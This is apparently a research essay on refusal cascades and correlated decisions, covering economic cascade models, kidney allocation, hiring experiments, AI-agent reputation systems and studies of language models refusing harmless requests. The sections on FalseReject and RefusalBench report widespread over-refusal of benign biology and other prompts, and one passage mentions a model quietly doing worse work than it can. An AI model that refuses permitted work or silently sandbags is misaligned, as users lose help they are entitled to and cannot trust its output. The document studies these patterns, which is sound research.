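Firm 1 has only its own check to go by, so its refusal reveals that the seller failed. If the seller passes Firm 2's check, the two results cancel out and Firm 2 accepts, so a second refusal reveals a second failure. Firm 3 then refuses whatever its own check shows, because even a seller who passes it is 70% likely to be bad. Firm 4 can work this out, so it learns nothing from Firm 3's refusal and faces the same choice as Firm 3. The same reasoning applies to each later firm, so a hundred firms could refuse this seller because of the first two failed checks.

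*Learning to Unlearn* (2025) states that when the starting odds are even, a cascade begins at the third decision if and only if the first two agree. If they disagree, the next two firms start afresh.

A good seller fails both of the first two checks 9% of the time. When ten firms decide in sequence, the later firms copy those two refusals, so a good seller has a 9% chance of being refused by all ten. If no firm could see the others' decisions, that chance would be about six in a million. Copying is very bad for the few good sellers who fail early, but it helps the firms and most good sellers because later firms make fewer mistakes than they would alone. The chance that a firm wrongly refuses a good seller falls from 30% for the first two firms to about 16% far down the line.

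Bikhchandani and colleagues also used cascades to explain why mass behaviour is fragile. The belief that this seller is bad stays at 84% however many firms refuse, so a little public news can overturn it. If one firm published a passed check, the next firm would start from a 70% belief that the seller is bad and could again go by its own result. Accepting the seller on a coin toss would not have this effect, because the toss doesn't reflect the result of any check, although the seller's later conduct might be informative.

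### When the refusals come from one model

Now suppose that three firms refuse a seller without seeing one another's decisions. If their checks are independent, the chance that the seller is bad is

$$\frac{0.7^3}{0.7^3 + 0.3^3} \approx 93\%$$

If all three firms run the same model, the second and third refusals only repeat the first, and the chance that the seller is bad is still 70%. An observer who counts the three refusals as independent would put it at about 93%. Someone who initially thinks it equally likely that the firms share a model or judge independently should put it at 76%, much closer to 70% than to 93%, because three matching refusals are more likely when the firms share a model.

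Mistaking refusals from one shared model for independent judgments can start a cascade that would not otherwise happen. Suppose three firms have refused a seller, who then passes a different, equally accurate check at a fourth firm. If the fourth firm knows that one model produced all three refusals, it puts the chance that the seller is bad at 50% and accepts. If it thinks the refusals were independent, it puts that chance at 84% and refuses. Good sellers are also more likely to face this situation when the first three firms share a model, because 30% of them get three refusals, compared with 2.7% when the checks are independent.

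Language models do not seem to follow others blindly in problems of this kind. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) gave nine models a private clue and the decisions of one to three advisers. When each source was right 70% of the time, the models gave both too little weight, about 0.71 times what Bayes' rule requires for the advisers' decisions and 0.85 times for their own clue. When each source was right 55% of the time, they gave the advisers' decisions too much weight, about 1.55 times the correct amount.

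The models gave human and AI advisers the same weight. The experiment didn't test whether the models would give less weight to three AI advisers that ran on one system, as the seller needs to do.

### How a refusal travels

The next decision-maker need not see the refusal itself. It can have an effect in at least five ways:

- A vendor may store an applicant's score and reuse it for another employer, as pymetrics did with its game results. This alone is a common cause, because the score would be the same if the first employer had said yes. It becomes a cascade if the refusal lowers the score, or keeps the applicant from experience that would have raised it.
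- Companies may share lists of those they have turned away, or consult commercial watch lists.
- Agents may read the ratings that other agents have left about a counterparty.
- A refusal can leave a gap, such as months without a job, and the next reader sees the gap but not the reason for it.
- Applicants may give up. Nobody refuses them after that, so records of decisions miss this effect entirely.

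Sometimes one refusal leads to another just because the person or thing is still available, which suggests that others have said no. A lender may worry that its rivals have already rejected an applicant (a form of adverse selection), and buyers become suspicious of a house that has been on the market for a year.

### Kidneys that earlier patients refused

In *The Sound of Silence*, Zhang (2009) studied the US system for allocating kidneys from dead donors, which offers each kidney to one patient after another until somebody accepts. The patient in thirtieth place knows that 29 others have refused it, but not why, and privacy rules and short deadlines leave little chance to ask. Zhang's data cover 9,384 decisions by patients at one large Texas organisation on 275 kidneys, all of which were eventually accepted. Patients accepted 2.9% of offers, and the average kidney went to the 34th person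 in line.

The data included both kidneys from 58 donors, and the two in each pair had identical clinical measures. Zhang sorted each pair by which kidney was placed sooner. On average, the one placed sooner went to the 30th patient and the other to the 45th. Sorting this way would produce a gap even by chance, so the difference is weaker evidence than it looks.

The better evidence comes from a statistical model of each patient's choice, which allowed for tissue match, the kidney's time in cold storage and the chance of a better offer later. Zhang found that a model in which patients inferred poor quality from earlier refusals fitted the data significantly better than one in which all the patients knew something bad about the kidney that the data did not record. The test depends on the assumed shape of the distributions.

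Patients with a perfect tissue match go to the front of the queue, so a refusal from one of them was a bad sign, and the kidney's perceived quality dropped at once. The next dozen or so patients were in a position to wait for an ideal kidney, so their refusals were only weak evidence of poor quality.

Zhang then simulated what patients would do with more or less information. An error is a decision that differs from what patients would choose if they knew each kidney's true quality, and the error rates are shares of all decisions.

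| What patients take into account | Wrongful refusals | Wrongful acceptances | Total patient welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own information only | 3.89% | 7.94% | 64.9 |
| Earlier refusals, without reasons | 10.08% | 0.82% | 88.6 |
| Earlier patients' information as well | 1.33% | 1.41% | 102.2 |

Patients who learned from earlier refusals wrongly turned down far more kidneys than patients who ignored them, but they were still better off because they accepted many fewer bad ones. When patients also knew the reasons for the earlier refusals, they made few errors of either kind, which almost eliminated the trade-off between the two. The welfare column covers only the patients, who are the ones refusing. In hiring, a similar measure would cover only employers and leave out the applicant, who suffers most from a wrongful refusal.

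### Callbacks and the length of unemployment

Employers seldom know how many others have rejected an applicant, but a long spell without work can suggest that many have. To test how employers respond to such spells, Kroft, Lange and Notowidigdo (2013), in *Duration Dependence and Labor Market Conditions*, sent invented résumés to real advertisements for sales, customer service and clerical jobs in the 100 largest US metropolitan areas. They sent 12,054 résumés for 3,040 openings, according to J-PAL's *Dependence Duration and Labor Market Conditions*. About a quarter of the invented applicants had jobs. The researchers randomly assigned the rest between 1 and 36 months of unemployment.

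Employers called about 7% of applicants for an interview after one month of unemployment and 4% after eight, after which the rate levelled off. At those rates, an applicant needs about 14 applications per callback after one month and 25 after eight. The 45% fall in callbacks is larger than the 33% penalty for Black-sounding names in an earlier experiment that Kroft and colleagues used as a benchmark.

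Since the gaps were random, differences between the applicants can't explain the fall, so employers must have been reacting to the gap itself. They may have taken it as a sign that other employers had found something wrong, or thought that skills fade. The effect was stronger where jobs were plentiful, which favours the first explanation. Someone still unemployed after eight months in a boom has probably been refused many times, while in a slump few firms are hiring. If employers were worried about fading skills, the effect should be about the same in both.

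This is good evidence for one link in the cascade, that an employment gap can lead to another refusal. The experiment did not follow applicants as far as a job offer, and because the applicants were invented, it could not measure how many real ones get discouraged and stop looking. It also does not show that more people end up unemployed, because a callback that one applicant loses may go to another.

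If many firms screened applicants with the same model, and that model lowered scores for employment gaps, one refusal could lead to others. Each refusal would lengthen the applicant's gap, and the longer gap would lower their score at every firm that used the model.

### Reputation systems for AI agents

Many designs for AI agents that trade with strangers rely on reputation to decide whom to trust. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes using reputation scores to filter which agents a client considers for a task, and capping the value of transactions for agents with low scores. A bad score then amounts to a refusal by everyone who uses the filter, and an agent that gets no work can't earn the ratings that would let it back in. Newcomers have a similar problem, known as the cold start, which *AgentReputation* (2026) lists as an open challenge.

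One such system, ERC-8004, is a public registry on Ethereum and other blockchains where anyone can register an AI agent and rate other people's. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected the registry's records on three blockchains from its launch in January 2026 to mid-May, covering more than 170,000 agents and 150,000 pieces of feedback. On each blockchain, at least 98.7% of the feedback came with no evidence of a payment or a completed task.

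The registry's own summary of an agent's ratings is a plain average, and it accepts almost any number as a rating. To move the average of $n$ ratings from $m$ to a target $t$, an attacker needs a single rating of

$$(n + 1)t - nm$$

The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, so one rating of about −155,000 would bring the average to zero. The median cost of posting a rating was between $0.003 and $0.055, depending on the blockchain. If buyers went by the raw average, a competitor could get an honest agent refused everywhere for a few cents.

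The standard includes a warning against using raw averages, and buyers are meant to choose which reviewers to trust, but that is currently hard. Xiong and colleagues flagged 59% to 91% of reviewers, depending on the blockchain, as probable fake accounts under common control. On Base, the blockchain with the most rated agents, removing the flagged accounts' feedback would leave 87% of those agents with none, which would put them back at the cold start.

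*Anduin* (2026) suggests calculating trust from settled payments instead of volunteered ratings, but an agent that has never been paid has no such history. *AgentValve* (2026) warns buyers against turning a global score directly into a payment decision, because nothing would then limit their losses. The warning is about paying bad sellers, but relying on the score this way can also shut out good ones.

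Other systems let agents gossip in ordinary language. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) had agents play a game in which one can give up $c$ so that another gains a larger amount $b$. The same two agents never meet twice, but the recipient can post a public message about how the donor behaved. Zhu and colleagues prove that cooperation can last if the game has no fixed end and agents value each round at least $c/b$ times as much as the one before, because agents can refuse to help those reported as unhelpful. Without messages, six of the eight language models tested never helped anyone, but with messages, the models helped 60% to 100% of the time.

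When Zhu and colleagues added an agent that never helped, the others helped it less and less as reports built up. They also tried two colluding agents that praised each other and spread false criticism. Most models compared the reports with their own experience and still did better than the colluders. The researchers nevertheless warn that people could exploit such systems to ostracise others unfairly.

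The refusals faced by the agent that never helped were not strictly a cascade, because it kept misbehaving and so gave new evidence for each refusal. A clearer test would be to plant one false report about a well-behaved agent and see whether the refusals continued.

### Herding among AI agents

No published study appears to have observed a refusal cascade among AI agents. The nearest evidence is about approval. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) ran 168,480 agents on 13 models, with all agents in a population using the same model. Each agent picked four of 48 newly generated songs by title, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. Some agents chose independently, while others saw how many recommendations each song already had.

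Agents that saw the counts tended to choose songs that were already popular. In nearly every population, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal to independent agents did. The recommendations also strayed from independent judgment about nine times as far as people's choices did in an earlier experiment, or four times as far when the list put popular songs first. In 15 of the 16 human groups, popularity moved back towards the songs' own appeal over time, but the AI populations did not reliably correct in this way.

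The comparison with people is loose, because they heard the songs and the agents only read the lyrics. More capable models also herded less, and GPT-5 came close to the human level when the list put popular songs first, so the newest models may herd even less on a task this simple. A more important difference for refusals is that the counts recorded only approvals. An unpopular song was left out because each agent had four slots to fill, and no agent saw that others had rejected it. It is unknown whether agents would give a count of refusals more or less weight than a count of recommendations.

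A fairly small experiment could show whether seeing earlier refusals makes an agent more likely to refuse. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) studied agents that decide whether to share a post after seeing how many of the accounts they follow have shared it. The researchers could predict how a post would spread through a whole network from one agent's responses, provided that they showed the agent those counts when measuring its responses. The equivalent test for refusals would give a screening agent the same applicant many times, randomly vary how many earlier refusals it sees, and record how often it refuses.

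## Experiments on whether language models refuse the same requests

In a cascade, a signal passes from one agent to the next. Language models can also refuse the same requests without such a signal, because their developers trained them on similar data and to follow similar rules. Researchers have studied this mainly with harmless requests that sound dangerous, since overlap in refusing truly dangerous ones is expected and mostly desirable. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models, which complied fully or partly only 21% of the time.

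### Overlap in false refusals

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *FalseReject*, directly measured how much the refusals of seven models overlap. They had a language model write prompts that sound harmful but aren't, and kept only those that at least one of four other models refused. Human annotators helped select about 1,100 of these for the test. For each pair of models, the researchers calculated the share of one model's refused prompts that the other also refused. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused about 67% of the prompts that GPT-4.5 refused, and GPT-4.5 refused about 77% of those that Claude refused.

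The two figures differ because the number of prompts that both models refused is divided by Claude's total refusals in one and by GPT-4.5's in the other. GPT-4.5 must therefore have refused about 15% more prompts than Claude (0.77/0.67). A very strict model will refuse most of what any other model refuses, whatever its reasons. This may partly explain why the overlap was above 80% for Qwen2.5-32B and DeepSeek-V3, whose refusals Zhang and colleagues describe as largely a subset of other models'.

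Whether a 67% overlap is high depends on how often Claude refuses overall. If Claude refused 67% of all the prompts, we would expect the same overlap even if the models refused independently. GPT-4.5 refused more than half of the prompts. The table uses the ratio $H$ from the first section to show what the two overlap figures would imply at three possible refusal rates.

| GPT-4.5 refuses | Claude refuses | Both refuse | Both would refuse if independent | Ratio $H$ |
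|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 44% | 34% | 22% | 1.5 |
| 60% | 52% | 40% | 31% | 1.3 |
| 70% | 61% | 47% | 43% | 1.1 |

The ratio is modest in every row, but the choice of prompts probably lowers it. Suppose two models each refuse 100 of 1,000 prompts, and 50 of these are the same. The overlap is 50%, five times the 10% expected by chance. If we remove 800 of the 850 prompts that neither model refuses, the overlap is still 50%, but each model now refuses half of the remaining 200 prompts. The overlap expected by chance is then also 50%, so the ratio falls from 5 to 1.

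*FalseReject* similarly discarded prompts that none of the four screening models refused. Eight models refused about 40% of the remaining prompts, compared with averages of 6% to 20% on four earlier sets of harmless prompts. Relative to chance, false refusals may therefore coincide much more across ordinary requests than the table suggests. As Jo and colleagues point out, measured agreement depends on which questions the researcher includes.

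### Refusals by models from 2026

The models in that comparison are now out of date. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) tested 19 newer ones in May 2026 on questions about protein design. They wrote 47 sets of three prompts. The prompts in each set described the same task, but the target protein came from humans in one, a dangerous pathogen such as tuberculosis in another, and a toxin or one of the most tightly controlled pathogens in the third. Each model received each prompt five times. The table gives refusal rates for some of the models.

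| Model | Human proteins | Toxins and tightly controlled pathogens |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot AI) | 91.5% | 95.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 76.6% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 57.9% | 87.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 33.3% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini (OpenAI) | 4.3% | 42.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (Google) | 3.8% | 17.0% |
| Grok 4.20 (xAI) | 3.0% | 81.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (DeepSeek) | 0.0% | 1.3% |

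DeepSeek V3.2, Amazon Nova Pro and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite answered every question about human proteins, so none of those questions was refused by all 19 models. Systemic exclusion, in the stronger sense of the term, was therefore zero for these harmless requests. This helps only people who can choose their model, and customers of a company's AI agent usually can't. The three models also refused fewer than half of a separate set of 15 prompts that any careful model should refuse.

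Refusals by successive models from one developer can be almost perfectly correlated. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 gave the same majority verdict on all 141 prompts. Opus 4.7 refused everything they refused and 23 more prompts, 21 of them about human proteins. Opus 4.6 refused only 15 of the 36 human-protein prompts that Opus 4.7 refused (about 42%). A company that ran Opus 4.6 would have gained nothing by keeping Opus 4.7 as a backup for refused prompts.

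A shared developer doesn't guarantee similar refusals, as the gap between OpenAI's two models shows. Strict models from different developers can also refuse different kinds of requests. GPT-5.5 refused 97% of requests to write analysis scripts but 57% of requests to predict a protein's structure. Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 refused fewer than half of the scripting requests, so a biologist whose script GPT-5.5 refused could often have got it from one of them. These three Claude models refused at least 70% of requests for most kinds of design work.

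Weidener and colleagues also grouped the models by which prompts they refused. The four Claude models were grouped with Kimi K2.6, Grok 4.20 and GPT-5.4 Mini, and all seven tended to refuse more often when the protein was more dangerous. This grouping pools all three kinds of protein, so part of the similarity is a shared and reasonable response to risk. DeepSeek R1 differed most from the other models, and its refusals correlated negatively with those of the Claude models (−0.23 to −0.33). But R1 openly declined only 0.3% of the time, so the negative correlation probably comes from off-topic or truncated answers that the researchers counted as refusals in some analyses.

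Biology is an unusually sensitive subject. *HealMed* (2026) reports few explicit refusals on open-ended medical questions in nine languages. GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. The older GPT-4o refused 0.44%, or about 16 of 3,600 questions, and about 14 of those refusals were in Swahili or Zulu. Refusals this rare can shut out very few users overall, but they may still fall on the same small group.

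False refusal rates vary widely between models, even on a single general test. An audit of 21 models, *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), found rates from 0.26% for a small DeepSeek model to 40.7% for Airavata. A model's false refusal rate was almost uncorrelated with how often it complied with harmful requests (−0.03), so making a model safe doesn't seem to force developers into the same false refusals.

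### Rules set by the provider

A provider's rules apply to every agent built on its model, and the protein tests suggest that these rules can have a strong effect. Of the 2,223 refusals that Weidener and colleagues recorded from Claude models, 2,218 cited a safety policy. On the 15 clearly dangerous prompts, every Claude refusal was a block by a content filter.

The researchers then tested whether a company could change these decisions through the system prompt, the standing instructions it gives a model. They tried four versions on five models and 36 of the prompts. One version had no instructions, one cast the model as a senior researcher, one identified the user as a credentialed scientist, and one instructed the model to refuse when in doubt. Refusal rates for Mistral Large 3, DeepSeek R1 and Amazon Nova Pro varied by 27 to 87 percentage points between versions. For the two Claude models,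 they varied by at most 6.7 points, all of it from questions about human proteins. Both Claude models refused every question about pathogens and toxins, even when the system prompt identified the user as a scientist.

This is consistent with a filter that works largely independently of the company's instructions, though Weidener and colleagues could not separate the effects of the filter from those of the model's training. Either way, two companies that gave Claude quite different instructions would have received the same refusals on these subjects.

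A provider's rule can affect an agent's answers without producing a visible refusal. Anthropic's June 2026 announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, describes safeguards in Fable 5 that send some requests to a weaker model. Agents built on Fable 5 inherit this rule, so users of different agents may get poorer answers to the same requests. Even without such a rule, a model could do worse work than it is capable of and not tell the user.

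Counts of open refusals miss both these cases and hedged answers, which were common in the protein tests. Nine of the 18 leading models refused fewer than half of the questions in the most dangerous group but gave only partial answers to at least 10% of them.

Correlated refusals can help a user whose task needs several models to agree. Weidener and colleagues point out that a single refusal stops an automated protein-design workflow. If each of ten steps runs on a different model, and each model independently refuses 10% of projects, about 35% of projects get through (0.9^10). If all ten models refuse the same projects, 90% get through. Correlated refusals hurt someone applying for jobs, who needs only one acceptance.

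### Model, task, persona and wording

Provider rules are only one influence on false refusals. To compare others, *No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) varied the model, task, persona and wording at once. It tested 16 small and mid-sized open models on judging whether one sentence follows from another, how polite a text is and how offensive a text is. The 15 personas included a Black person, a Muslim person and a woman.

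The model had the largest effect on false refusals, followed by the task, the persona and the wording. On the offensiveness task, the false refusal rate ranged from 0% for Qwen2.5-32B to 87% for Llama2-13B. The average rate across models was 15% for offensiveness, 6% for politeness and 1% for the logic task. Across personas, the average ranged from about 4% for an able-bodied person to 15% for a Black person.

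The prompts asked models to speak for a persona, typically by asking how a Black person would classify a text. The experiment therefore shows how models react to speaking for someone, and possibly to the mere mention of race, but not whether they refuse Black users more often. The test in which the system prompt described the user as a credentialed scientist comes closer to varying who is asking, and the Claude models' behavior hardly changed in that test.

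Prompt wording came last in the overall ranking, but it strongly affected some models. A third of the prompts let the model explain its answer, a third asked for only a label, and a third asked for only a label and insisted that the model pick one. On the offensiveness task, Qwen1.5-32B refused 52% of the time when it could explain its answer and 17% on average across all three formats, so nearly all its refusals came from the format that allowed explanations. The same was true of Gemma2-9B. This effect is hard to see in the overall ranking because the ranking also averages over models that hardly ever refuse.

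Two agents that share a model and similar instructions should therefore refuse at similar rates on the same task, and probably in many of the same cases. The overlap in cases is an inference, because Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues compared refusal rates and did not measure whether the refusals fell on the same texts. A small difference in the required answer format could make the two agents refuse at different rates. For example, an agent screening applicants that must answer "accept" or "reject" has little room to decline the task, though it can still reject the applicant.

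Post-training data can also make unrelated models behave alike. Zhang and colleagues trained five raw models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on the same general instructions. They refused 30% to 43% of the harmless test prompts. When examples from *FalseReject* made up about a tenth of the training data, all five refused only 1% to 4%. Shared data that taught models to refuse too much could presumably spread false refusals just as widely.

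### Earlier experiments on shared errors

Experiments on older systems looked at shared mistakes instead of refusals. In 2022, Bommasani and colleagues tested the effect of shared data by training models to predict different facts from US census records, such as whether someone had a job or health insurance. They trained the models either all on the same sample of people or each on its own sample of the same population. The models were about equally accurate either way, but their errors generally fell on the same people more often when they had shared a sample. The effect nearly disappeared when the researchers compared racial groups instead of individuals, so an audit by race would have missed it.

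Bommasani and colleagues' results for shared foundation models partly contradicted their hypothesis. In a test on photographs of celebrities, one model had to detect earrings and another necklaces. Models trained from scratch on these photographs shared more errors than models built on CLIP. The researchers suspected that the models trained from scratch had all learned quirks of the photographs, and that CLIP's much broader training helped to prevent this. With the language model RoBERTa, a training method that left 99.92% of the weights unchanged led to about as many shared errors as one that adjusted them all. The proportion of weights that two systems have in common is therefore a poor guide to how often they will fail together.

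Commercial services from different companies can also fail on the same cases. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) compared three services from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon on each of 11 datasets. The services recognise speech, facial expressions or the sentiment of a text. On every dataset, all three were wrong together more often than they would have been if their errors were independent. The table shows four of the datasets.

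| Dataset | Error rates of the three services | All wrong if independent | All wrong in fact | Ratio $H$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (sentiment) | 13.6%, 21.9%, 48.4% | 1.4% | 4.3% | 3 |
| DIGIT (speech) | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 2.7% | 12.9% | 5 |
| WAIMAI (sentiment) | 11.0%, 15.1%, 18.1% | 0.3% | 6.5% | 22 |
| AMNIST (speech) | 1.5%, 1.5%, 4.3% | 0.001% | 0.2% | about 200 |

The highest ratio belongs to the dataset with the fewest shared failures, because accurate services would almost never all fail by chance.

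Improvements to individual services did little to help the people whom every service had failed. When one service improved from one year to the next, cases that the other two also got wrong made up 27% of the errors it could have corrected but only 10% of those it did correct. Amazon's sentiment service corrected 303 earlier errors on the WAIMAI dataset, and at least one of the other two services had already classified each of those cases correctly.

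Some of this agreement may arise because certain cases are hard for everyone. Toups and colleagues chose not to adjust for difficulty, arguing that it depends on who is judging, and noted that the examples they inspected were easy for people. Jo and colleagues' later work on exam questions suggests that such an adjustment could remove much of the excess agreement. In a comparison on images of skin disease, dermatologists' outcomes were more alike than the models', so human judgment doesn't always add variety. However, the models agreed with one another more on darker skin than on lighter skin, while the dermatologists did not.

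### Refusing a request and refusing a counterparty

None of the refusal experiments above had an agent decide whether to deal with a particular seller, customer or other agent, so they provide little evidence on whether different models would avoid the same counterparties. The closest evidence so far is the gossip experiment by Zhu and colleagues, in which agents helped an uncooperative agent less and less. The experiment included only one such agent, so it could not show whether different models would pick out the same ones from a larger group.

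Results on refused requests may not carry over to whether agents turn away the same people or businesses. A false refusal usually comes from safety training or a filter that reacts to a sensitive topic. An agent that turns down a supplier over a late delivery is following its owner's instructions, which need not involve a safety filter. Two models could therefore decline very different questions and still reject the same suppliers, or the reverse. Tests of whether models make the same errors when rating résumés are more relevant, because the model carries out the task and its rating determines whether someone is turned away.

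## Simulated hiring and trading with many language models

In several simulations, researchers had language models screen applicants or choose trading partners, then counted the candidates that nearly every model passed over. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* has the most data, combining résumé ratings by 20 models with exam answers from two public leaderboards, Helm and HuggingFace.

### Models that make the same mistakes

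| Dataset | Models | Cases | Agreement in error | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 questions | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 questions | 42% | 13% |
| Résumés | 20 | 1,800 pairings of a résumé and a job | correlation of about 0.65 | 0 |

For the exams, the researchers looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often the two picked the same wrong answer. Counting all answers would have made any two good models look alike, because both are usually right. A résumé has no correct score, so the researchers rated 450 of the résumé pairings themselves and correlated the models' deviations from those ratings.

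Every pair of models on HuggingFace and 97.5% of pairs on Helm agreed more often than they would by chance. A shared origin explains part of this agreement. On HuggingFace, agreement was about 8 percentage points higher for pairs with the same base architecture and 7 points higher for pairs from the same company.

More accurate models also made more similar errors. The Helm results imply that when two models of average accuracy from different companies are both wrong, they pick the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The figure is 74% for two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average, and 52% for two that are each one standard deviation less accurate. The difference is smaller on HuggingFace (45% against 39%). Newer models may therefore be more likely to give the same wrong answer when they err, though they err on fewer questions.

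Buying models from two suppliers may not give a company the variety it wants. One model from Google and one from the firm Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Shared errors also make one model a poor check on another. When the researchers used one model's answers to grade the others, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked shared mistakes as correct. An employer that used a second model to audit a screening agent's rejections could have the same problem.

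The chance figures for the exams are probably too low. They assume that a model that errs is equally likely to pick any wrong option, but some wrong options are picked more often than others. If 70% of the models that miss a Helm question pick one option and the rest split evenly between the other two, two such models answering independently will agree about 54% of the time. Whether this counts as monoculture depends on why models pick the popular option. People may often pick it too, or it may attract only systems that learned from the same text.

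The résumé correlation has a similar weakness, because the researchers measured every model's error against the same human rating. When that rating is too low, all the models look too generous. If the human's ratings were as noisy as the models', even independent models would show a correlation of 0.5, so the observed 0.65 is less striking than it seems.

### Twenty firms and sixty résumés

The same researchers used the résumé ratings in the interview simulation mentioned earlier. Twenty firms with varied models left about 20% of applicants without an interview, compared with 0.3% if the firms had chosen independently. All the firms advertise the same job, so with one shared model they would all interview the same quarter of applicants and leave out the other 75%. Using varied models therefore prevented most of that exclusion, but the 20 firms still left out as many people as five or six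 independent firms would.

The particular mix of models made less difference. Exclusion was somewhat higher when all the models came from one company, or when each firm used one of the companies' latest models, but in both cases it was far lower than when all firms used a single model.

Some of the excluded 20% were probably poor candidates. The 60 résumés were split equally among three fields (general IT, web development, and consulting and finance), so most applicants for any one job came from another field. The exclusion rate doesn't account for how well applicants suited the job, so it doesn't measure how many good ones the firms missed.

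In a second simulation, 30 firms each hired one of the 60 applicants, so 30 people went without a job whichever models the firms used. Each applicant ranked the firms at random. The results broadly followed Peng and Garg's theory, in which sharing a model helps the applicants who get hired. If all the firms rank applicants the same way, the top applicant takes their favourite job, the next takes their favourite of those left, and so on. The 30 successful applicants then get about their third choice on average. As the firms' rankings became more varied, hired applicants got jobs lower on their own lists.

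A shared model also reduced the advantage of applying widely. Someone who sent 30 applications was about twice as likely to get a job as someone who sent one, compared with about seven times as likely when firms ranked applicants at random.

Firms did worst when they all shared a single model, and hired fewer of the applicants whom the researchers had rated highest. They did best when each used one of the latest models. These models agreed with one another more than randomly chosen models did, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of variety. The shared model was picked at random from the 20, so it was often weak, and firms that all shared the best model might do better than this comparison suggests.

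### Why post-trained models reject the same people

Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, compared raw models with their post-trained versions to find out where such agreement comes from. They used ten open models from ten developers and invented 760 hiring decisions across 76 occupations. In each, the model had to name which of two applicants to interview for a single vacancy.

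The researchers varied one applicant's name and graduation year to suggest that the person was Black or white, male or female, and over or under 40. Everything else about the two applicants stayed the same. Each model judged each version 20 times, with the varied applicant listed first in half of them. The researchers counted that applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose the other applicant more than half the time.

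| Share of applicants excluded | Raw models | Post-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 5.6% | 17.3% |
| Least excluded demographic group | 2.9% | 12.2% |
| Most excluded demographic group | 8.3% | 21.7% |

The overall rise could reflect shared good judgment as well as shared prejudice, because the measure doesn't distinguish between them. If every model decided by tossing a coin, at least nine of the ten would reject the applicant 1.1% of the time (11 chances in 1,024). If all ten always agreed, as faultless judges would, they would exclude 50% of applicants, because one of the two has to lose. That is a far higher rate than the post-trained models produced.

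Much of the rise probably reflects agreement on merit. Bone and colleagues measured how well each applicant's skills, job title and degree matched the vacancy. These matches explained 9.3% of the variation in the raw models' choices and 16.5% in the post-trained models'. After post-training, the correlation between the models' average choices in each contest, with demographic differences removed, rose by 0.38, while the correlation between their demographic biases rose by only 0.09.

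The raw models' low rate is also partly due to their incompetence. The raw versions of Granite 4 and Moonlight showed no significant response to any of the three measures of fit. A model that always picked the first applicant listed would choose each one exactly half the time, which counts as accepting both. Two such models among the ten would make exclusion impossible. Employers would be unlikely to screen applicants with a model like that, so the 5.6% doesn't show what they could achieve by choosing different models.

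The difference between age groups is better evidence of a shared bias. Among applicants over 40, 20.1% were excluded, meaning that they lost at nine or more of the ten post-trained models, compared with 14.5% of those under 40. The two groups had the same qualifications and faced the same rivals. All ten models favoured younger applicants, by between 1 and 13 percentage points. On average, being older lowered the chance of winning a given contest by about 6 points, from roughly even odds, but it made exclusion 39% more likely. A modest bias has a large effect on exclusion when all the models are biased in the same direction.

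A graduation year may convey more than age. If one applicant graduated in 1999 and another with the same job title graduated in 2015, a model might infer that the younger one was promoted faster. An employer might consider that relevant, although the older applicant would lose out either way.

Bone and colleagues also compared successive versions of one model, Olmo, to see which stage of post-training introduced the bias. Olmo's penalty for older applicants doubled from 5 to 10 points during supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and barely changed after that. The same stage brought the largest improvement in matching skills to jobs. Because this comparison covers only one model, it suggests but does not establish a pattern in post-training generally.

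One applicant always gets the interview in these contests, so the decisions are capacity-limited. The applicant also meets the same rival at all ten models, whereas a real applicant would face different competitors at each firm. A variant without a rival comes closer to a threshold decision, because a strict shared standard can turn away both applicants in a pair. When the models rated one applicant at a time from 1 to 10, exclusion rates across demographic groups ranged from 0.4% to 0.9% for raw models and from 47% to 55% for post-trained ones. These levels depend heavily on which rating counts as a rejection.

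### What ten copies of one model are worth

Post-training can also make copies of one model agree more often. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, using agents that bet on which of two answers to a question was true. A prediction market combines such bets into a price, which should be more reliable than any one bettor if the bettors make different mistakes.

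A market of ten agents running on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, picked the right answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for an agent working alone, a difference within the margin of error. Markets of 5, 20 and 40 agents did about as well. The agents mostly got the same questions wrong, with an average correlation of 0.70 between any two agents' errors.

The cost of this correlation follows from a standard formula in survey statistics. Suppose $N$ forecasters have errors of equal variance $\sigma^2$, and every pair has correlation $\rho$. The variance of their average error is then

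$$\frac{\sigma^2}{N}\bigl(1 + (N-1)\rho\bigr)$$

With independent forecasters it would be $\sigma^2$ divided by their number. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent forecasters:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

By this formula, ten agents with a correlation of 0.70 are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. That number can't exceed $1/\rho$ however many agents join, so a thousand copies of the model are also equivalent to about 1.4. The formula assumes all agents are equally reliable and equally correlated, and Begin and colleagues treat it as an approximation because a market price isn't a simple average.

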